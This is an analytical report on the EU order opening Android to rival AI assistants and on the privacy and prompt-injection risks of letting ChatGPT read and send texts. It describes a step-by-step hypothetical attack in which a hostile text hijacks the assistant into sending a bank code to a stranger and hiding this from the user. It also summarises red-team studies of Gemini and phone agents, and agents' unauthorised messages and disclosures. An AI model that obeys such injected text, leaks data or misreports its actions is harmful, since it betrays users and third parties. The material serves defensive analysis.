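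The complaint about live data is weaker in the form the two executives give it. They warn of "continuous, hidden background access", but the Commission says rivals must meet the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google. If Android shows an indicator when Gemini is listening, it could show one for ChatGPT too. But Google knows how its own app handles the recordings and would have to trust another company's promises about how a rival app handles them.

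Their post also cites fraud figures, such as $442 billion lost to scams worldwide in one year. Those losses are a good reason to protect phones, but they cover scams in general and don't show how much harm rival assistants would add. Twelve outside security specialists, including people from several testing and certification companies, signed the post. They asked for close consultation with experts, which is compatible with carrying out the order.

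Apple (2026) raised similar objections to the April draft, including the risk of accidental recording by assistants that listen for a hotword. Like Google, Apple has an interest in the outcome, because Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone. Tech Policy Press describes the two companies' privacy and security arguments as part of a lobbying campaign. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it would not make an attack on an assistant less harmful.

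The Commission answers that users decide which assistants get access, existing EU privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply, and Google may take measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect Android. Daring Fireball is therefore wrong to claim that Google cannot apply any checks to rival assistants. The five restricted features are also those that let an assistant do the most with apps and personal data, apart from the live data that Google wants to include.

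### Google as the judge of its rivals

Wolters Kluwer instead criticizes the scheme for the control it gives Google over Gemini's competitors. Google will write the detailed criteria they must meet, approve the outside certifiers, and appoint the body that hears appeals. It can also revoke certificates and temporarily suspend an assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm, but the decision doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be.

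Suppose ChatGPT passed certification and then, after an update, sent several texts to the wrong people. Google might reasonably see a risk to users and suspend ChatGPT's access. OpenAI might reply that Gemini makes similar mistakes and that Google is treating the two differently. Without published standards for both assistants, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Google had acted for safety or commercial reasons.

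The analysis also finds a contradiction with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, which held that a gatekeeper must not decide which companies benefit from Article 6(7), and that a lack of trust is too subjective to justify excluding them. Under the new scheme, Google makes a similar judgement. According to the analysis, the likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the headphones, watches and other devices in the Apple case.

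Unlike a headset that connects automatically, an assistant could misread a message and send money to the wrong person. That seems a good reason to treat them differently. The extra risk justifies an assessment, but it doesn't necessarily justify letting the assistant's main competitor run it.

Google and its legal critic disagree about how much control Google has. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that outside certifiers could approve an app "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". According to Wolters Kluwer, Google chooses those certifiers and can revoke their certificates. If that is right, the dispute is only about whether Google should also have the final say on each approval. A final say would let Google stop an unsafe assistant before it reached anyone, but would make the independent certifiers little more than advisers.

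Some changes since the April draft may make it harder to detect unfair treatment. For hotwords and app actions, the draft required Google to provide APIs, the documented connections that let one program use another. The final version more often describes the result Google must achieve. A rival can test whether an API works as documented, but may struggle to prove that a looser arrangement is less effective than Gemini's. Google will also have to prepare fewer of its progress reports for publication, unless the Commission asks for more.

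### Google's court challenge

On 28 September 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the case as T-639/26. Sood (2026) reported in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* that Google was also challenging a separate order to share search data with rivals.

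Google says both orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Some coverage makes it easy to confuse the two orders. The headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) quotes Google's competition director, who was referring to people's private searches, not to assistants on Android.

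Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as under appeal on 2 December, with no ruling. Asking the court to annul a Commission decision does not automatically suspend it, so Google has to keep preparing for the 2027 deadlines unless the court orders otherwise. The court could uphold the decision, or annul some or all of it after rivals have started building products that rely on it.

### What the order would add to ChatGPT

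The features found in November appear to use access that Android already offers through permissions, notification access and the default assistant role. App Functions, Computer Control and certification do not appear in any of the strings that Mehta and AssembleDebug published.

OpenAI therefore doesn't need to wait for Android 18 and could also release these features outside Europe, though it would still need Google Play's approval for texts and call logs. This conclusion rests on the published strings, and other code in the app could show that OpenAI is preparing for the European channels too.

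For texting, the order would mainly benefit people who want to keep Gemini as their default assistant. ChatGPT could send a text through an app action in Google Messages, without SMS permission or default status. The ban on requiring default status applies to the features in the order, and it is unclear whether Google would also have to change its Play policy on SMS permissions. That might not matter for sending texts, since the app action would not need those permissions.

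It is less certain that ChatGPT could read texts, because rivals are entitled to the access that Google's own services have, and Gemini can't read messages directly from the messaging app. Unless Google Messages offers an action for reading messages, ChatGPT would still need Android's permission to read stored texts. App actions might let ChatGPT send RCS messages, but equal treatment alone would not give those messages end-to-end encryption, since Google doesn't offer it for messages written with Gemini.

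The order could remove the need for ChatGPT to ask for access to every notification in order to skip a song. If Google let ChatGPT control media through Android's system features, a user could refuse notification access and still say "Pause the music". The Commission leaves the technical method to Google, so this will depend on how Google implements the order.

Dots could gain more than the ordinary ChatGPT assistant would, because access to screen automation and background execution would let an agent work in the phone's apps, including those with no ChatGPT plugin. For example, it could reorder a prescription in a local pharmacy's app using the account the user was already signed in to. The pharmacy would not have to build anything for OpenAI, but it might have little control over how the agent used its app.

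Much of this would be available only in the EU. From August 2027, if OpenAI had built the feature and passed certification, someone in Lyon could ask ChatGPT to book a table through the restaurant's app. Someone in Chicago could use ChatGPT to find the table but would have to finish the booking in the app themselves, unless Google opened the same channels outside the EU.

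## Privacy, hostile messages and mistaken actions

ChatGPT would handle names, numbers, private messages and whatever was on the screen, whether it reached the phone through today's permissions or through the channels Google must open in Europe. OpenAI might keep or use that data in ways people didn't expect. A stranger might send a text that takes control of the assistant. Even without an attacker, ChatGPT might text the wrong person when two contacts share a name.

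### What could happen to a text after ChatGPT reads it

ChatGPT's answers normally come from models on OpenAI's servers, so if ChatGPT summarised a text message or read it aloud, the message would probably leave the phone and become part of a conversation on those servers.

The consent requests published by Mehta and AssembleDebug list what ChatGPT would access, but not how long OpenAI would keep the data, whether it would train models on it, or how a user could delete it. OpenAI might explain this on another screen or in its general privacy terms. It might also write new rules for phone data before a launch, so its current terms for chats may not apply.

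The app's design determines how many of a user's texts reach the model. If a user asked, "When is Mum's operation?", the app could search the texts on the phone and send the model only the one with the date. A simpler design would send the model Mum's last hundred texts to find the answer. Both designs would fit the same Android permission and consent request, so the user could not tell which one they had accepted.

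Deleting the chat might leave copies of the operation's date in ChatGPT's memory of the user and in a file on a Dot's cloud computer. Turning off the SMS permission would stop the app from reading more texts, but it would not retrieve anything the app had already sent. If "this workspace" means a company account, employees would also need to know whether their employer could see personal texts that ChatGPT had read.

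People at OpenAI might read some of this material. OpenAI says trained staff assess conversations and accounts it has flagged, for example over possible violence. Their access to user information is limited and confidential, but they consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. If a user had asked ChatGPT to read out their messages, a reviewer could see what other people had written. A threat someone had sent the user might even have triggered the flag.

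### People who never agreed

Consent requests go only to the phone's owner. If Marta texts a friend that she is looking for a new job, and the friend lets ChatGPT read their texts, nobody asks Marta for permission and she may never find out. The same is true of everyone in the friend's contacts and call log, including people who have chosen not to use ChatGPT.

A friend usually decides each time whether to pass on a confidence, but an assistant with standing access might use the information in a task that has nothing to do with Marta. This difference weakens the argument that Marta gave up control when she sent the text, even though her friend could show it to anyone and backup apps already copy whole message histories.

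OpenAI has tested something close to this with Dots. It gave Dots a series of related tasks, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for the model that powered Dots at launch. What a Dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the Dot had to work it out from records, earlier decisions and common sense.

The Dots committed no severe breaches, but OpenAI flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of samples when five tasks separated the first from the last, and in 19.7% when ten did. These figures include carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, as well as other violations such as editing a shared document.

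OpenAI describes these as actions with limited consequences that a reasonable user may not strongly object to. That standard doesn't consider whether other people would object. Marta, for example, might object strongly if her friend's Dot mentioned Marta's job search while arranging a dinner that included her manager.

### How a text message could give ChatGPT orders

Google's security executives warn about prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. Text messages are an obvious route for it because anyone who has or guesses a user's number can text them.

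Suppose ChatGPT can read texts, look up contacts and send messages, and the user asks, "Any new texts?" An attack could go like this:

1. The app fetches the unread messages. One is from an unknown number and looks like a delivery notice.
2. Part of that message is meant for the AI. It asks for a recent text from the user's bank.
3. The model should report this to the user as a suspicious request. Instead, it treats the request as part of its task.
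4. The model finds the bank's text, which might contain a login code, and sends it to the stranger.
5. ChatGPT tells the user that they have one delivery notice.

The stranger never had access to the phone. Android would allow each step because the user had granted the ChatGPT app permission to read and send texts. The fault lies in how the model handles language, because it receives both the user's request and the stranger's message as text, and nothing in the wording reliably shows which it should follow. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

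The attack requires ChatGPT to be able to read instructions in a stranger's message, access private data and send that data out. If ChatGPT could not read messages from strangers, the attacker could not reach it by text. If it had no private data, there would be little to steal, although it could still send spam in the user's name. If it could not send anything out, the worst result might be a false summary, such as a made-up warning that the user's account was locked.

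Access to contacts gives the attacker more targets. A hijacked assistant could text the user's friends, who would trust a message from a number they knew. If the friends' assistants also read the message and followed its instructions, the attack would spread by itself.

### The 2025 attacks on Gemini

Attacks of this general kind can work on a real assistant. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, using only their own accounts. They put instructions for Gemini in places such as a meeting title. When the user later asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title and treated the text in it as instructions to follow.

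The three researchers present 14 scenarios. In one, Gemini opened the windows of a smart home, and in another it started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. Some actions began only after the user typed an ordinary reply such as "thanks", which would make it hard for a victim to connect the action with the invitation.

In another demonstration, Gemini leaked the titles of six meetings by opening a web address that contained them. The attacker's website received the titles without Gemini sending a message, so blocking SMS alone might not be enough. If ChatGPT could read texts but not send them, it would still need strict limits on the links it could open.

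Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, although the individual ratings in the paper give ten out of 14, or 71%. These ratings combine the possible damage with how easy the attack would be, so they don't measure how often attacks succeeded. Most threats scored highly for likelihood because the attacker needed only ordinary equipment and the victim's email address.

Nassi and colleagues reported the problems to Google in February 2025, and Google deployed fixes before they published. It required more confirmations for sensitive actions, handled web links more strictly and added software to detect injected instructions. The researchers estimated that combining defences like these would reduce every threat to medium risk or below. This estimate is also a rating, based on how much harder an attack would become, and they did not repeat the attacks to test it.

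### Tests of phone agents in 2026

More recent experiments have measured how often such attacks succeed. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents that operate Android apps by tapping and typing, using 142 tasks across 13 apps. In each task, the user wanted something harmless, but the researchers had planted a malicious instruction where the agent would come across it, such as in an email, a text, a web page or a calendar entry. Afterwards, a program checked the phone for signs of harm, such as an email to the attacker's address. An AI judge decided the unclear cases. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.1% of the 76 cases they checked.

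When agents reached the planted instruction, they followed it at least partly in 40.4% to 66.9% of cases. Emails and texts worked against all the general-purpose models. Chen and colleagues suggest that messages may carry an implied authority that agents rarely question.

Attacks hidden in a tool's output had the lowest success rate with every agent. This result is more encouraging for ChatGPT, which would probably read texts through a dedicated tool. Its model might therefore be less likely to follow malicious instructions in a text than an agent that finds the same words in an app. But the tool attacks in the experiment imitated a compromised outside service. Chen and colleagues did not test a trustworthy tool that delivers a stranger's text unchanged.

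The researchers also told two of the models to distrust what they found in apps. The attacks' success rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0% for one model and from 57.9% to 41.5% for the other. However, the number of tasks in which the model resisted the attack but failed to do what the user wanted rose from 2 to 20 for the first and from 5 to 19 for the second. An assistant that stops work whenever a message looks odd is safer, but people may stop using it or turn the protection off.

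*Not an A11y* (2026) reports that hostile notifications worked in 80% of cases against a phone agent running on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, though another model was less vulnerable to several of the attacks. Such notifications are relevant here because OpenAI seems to want notification access for media control. In *MobileProbe* (2026), attacks that adapted to what the agent was doing succeeded more than 85% of the time against all three agents tested.

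None of these experiments tested ChatGPT. The models used by Chen and colleagues, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best ones available in December 2026, and the main test added no safety instructions. The results show what can happen when an agent reads hostile material without much protection, but not how likely a text is to hijack a finished ChatGPT feature.

### OpenAI's results for its own agents

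OpenAI reports much better results. In its own tests of instructions hidden in outside material, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. The failure rate fell from about one in 27 to one in 476.

A low success rate can still leave many victims when messages are cheap to send. If one hostile text in 476 succeeded, an attacker who reached 100,000 assistants would hijack about 210 of them. These figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI's test attacks are not a sample of real texts and a finished product would have other defences.

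Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, on a set of 1,810 attacks involving coding, computer use and other tools. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The tests of Dots come closest to the situation of an assistant reading a user's messages. OpenAI ran 100 trials, each with 334 harmless emails and 166 malicious ones written by an automated attacker. The attacker had a copy of the rules on when a Dot must ask for approval. It tried to make the Dot reveal private information, forward mail or redirect payments, but none of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. In a second test, the attacker kept rewriting a single email in response to what the Dot did, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

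These results are strong, but they don't prove that Dots are immune. With no successes in 100 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical rule. All the malicious emails also came from versions of one automated attacker, and a person might think of an attack it didn't try.

Human testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain, but says exploiting them usually takes a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

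The figures describe the Dots that OpenAI launched in September. OpenAI has since changed the model behind them and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for newer models. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI strengthened its browser agent in December 2025, after its own testers had found a new class of attacks, and said prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon.

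### How often agents make mistakes without an attacker

Phone agents also fail for reasons unrelated to attacks. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the six agents failed before reaching the planted instruction in 12 to 53 of the 142 tasks (8% to 37%). The four general-purpose models failed in 12 to 24 tasks, fewer than the two specialised ones. These agents misread screens, planned badly or tapped the wrong thing.

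Every task contained an attack, and an agent could still fail after reaching it, so those numbers don't measure a normal error rate. The tasks were also harder than most calls and texts. To send a message by operating the screen, an agent has to open the right app, find the right conversation, type in the right box and press the right button. With a dedicated tool, the model supplies a phone number and the message text, and Android does the rest.

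OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, gives a rough idea of how newer models handle long tasks. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task. These scores don't measure how often ChatGPT would get phone calls wrong.

A dedicated tool would remove most navigation errors, but the model could still make errors of judgement, such as picking the wrong Sam, inventing an excuse for being late or mistaking "I should text Priya" for a request to do it. OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces are more relevant to these errors. The company had models use messaging, email and other work apps, and deliberately gave them ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but there was always a safe way to finish the task.

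OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of rules for when the model should stop and ask the user. The table shows how often each model caused some of the unwanted outcomes.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those measured | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
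| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The newer model made far fewer mistakes even without the policy. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. Even a low rate would matter for actions people take often, though. An assistant that sent ten texts a day and got 1% of them wrong would make a mistake about every ten days. Many of these mistakes would be harmless.

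Mistakes can also happen when the user changes their mind. OpenAI tested whether Dots would adapt if someone changed the scope of a task or withdrew permission partway through. Dots passed in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. The four cases they failed were partly ambiguous. So a Dot should find it easier to handle "Don't text Marta after all" than a vaguer message like "Marta might be asleep."

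### Whether the safeguards would work

#### Separate permissions

InternetUA says Android's separate permissions would let someone allow media control without giving ChatGPT access to messages. That is true of the SMS permissions, but notification access could still show ChatGPT message previews.

Separate permissions limit the damage from both attacks and mistakes. An assistant without access to the call log can't reveal who called, and one without SMS access can't text the wrong person by itself. The weak point is that OpenAI asks for permission to read and send texts in a single request. With both abilities, an attacker could use an incoming text to give the assistant instructions and an outgoing one to extract private information. A "read only" or "send only" choice inside ChatGPT would let users allow one without the other.

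#### Confirmation before sending

A confirmation can stop both a hijacked message and an honest mistake, but only if it contains enough information. In the bank example, "Send your bank's message to a number you've never contacted?" would probably help, but "Send it?" would not. The app should take the recipient and wording directly from the message it is about to send, because a hijacked model might describe the message falsely.

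There is less evidence on whether people would read the question. Someone who is driving can say "yes" automatically, even when the model asks at the right moment. Nassi and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on users to protect themselves, because most are not security experts and may not understand what they have allowed. They give no figures for how often people read confirmations. OpenAI's comparison doesn't measure this either, since it tests how the model behaves when it has rules about asking.

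People will probably pay less attention to confirmation requests the more often ChatGPT makes them, and a proposal by Nassi and colleagues could make them frequent. They recommend a confirmation for each tool that an agent uses after the first. "Call Sam back" could involve the contacts, the call log and the calling tool, so a strict version of this rule might interrupt the user twice before the phone rang.

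A better fit would be their proposal that the assistant ask for confirmation when an action involves outside material, such as a stranger's text. ChatGPT could then send "I'm ten minutes late" with little fuss but stop to ask if it had just read a message from an unknown number. The rule would be less useful for a request such as "Reply to Dave with the address he needs", where the outside message is supposed to influence the answer.

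They also suggest a short countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort because it relies on the user to notice the attack. A ten-second delay before a text is sent would give users some of the protection they have on calls, where they can hang up.

#### Limits on a locked phone

Blocking access to texts on a locked phone would keep them from someone who picked it up, and would stop a Dot from obeying a hostile text while the phone was in a bag. It wouldn't help in the earlier example, where the user had unlocked the phone and asked for new messages. It would also block useful requests from people who are driving or can't easily use a touchscreen.

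#### Model training and a second check

OpenAI's results suggest that training can make an agent much more resistant to hijacking. Chen and colleagues found that the most capable agent in their test was also the easiest to hijack, perhaps because it was better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. GPT-6 Astra, however, is both more capable and more resistant than its predecessor. OpenAI trained it specifically against automated attacks, so general ability alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

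Dots have a second safeguard, a separate model that reviews certain actions and can block them. OpenAI tested it on invented examples of forbidden actions, including unapproved messages, and on 5,000 real requests from its employees' Dots to measure how often it refused them. The reviewer generally did well but was slightly weaker when it was unclear what the user had authorised. This would be the case, for example, if a Dot sent a text nobody asked for under a broad instruction such as "keep my evening on track".

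### The case that the risks are manageable

Phone assistants have placed calls and sent texts for years. People have put up with the occasional call to the wrong person because the feature is useful and most errors are easy to explain. Gemini already both reads and sends messages, so ChatGPT would not be the first assistant to do so. When researchers found serious weaknesses in Gemini, Google fixed them without removing Gemini's access to the phone.

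This is good evidence about ordinary mistakes but weaker evidence about hostile messages, because older voice assistants mostly matched a spoken command to a fixed action. They could misunderstand "Call Sam", but they didn't interpret incoming texts in a way that could change their task. Gemini is a fairer comparison, and Nassi and colleagues succeeded in attacking it.

They also acknowledge that few such attacks had occurred outside research by 2025, which is one reason many companies considered the danger small. That record is only partly reassuring, because criminals had less to gain when few assistants could both read private messages and send them.

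Google bases its warnings about rival assistants in Europe on the same danger, but its own product shows that careful limits can make some access acceptable. OpenAI could begin with actions that do little harm when they go wrong, such as skipping a song. ChatGPT could also enter a number in the dialler or draft a text in the messaging app, and leave the user to place the call or send the message. An attacker would then have to fool the user as well as the model. Letting ChatGPT send messages directly to a known contact, after reading the name and wording aloud, is riskier but still seems reasonable for many people.

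A Dot that reads every incoming text and can send replies without asking is much harder to defend. OpenAI has advised people to give its agents specific instructions, according to Fortune. That is sensible for a request like "Text Priya that I'm ten minutes late", but difficult with an agent meant to find work the user hasn't thought of.
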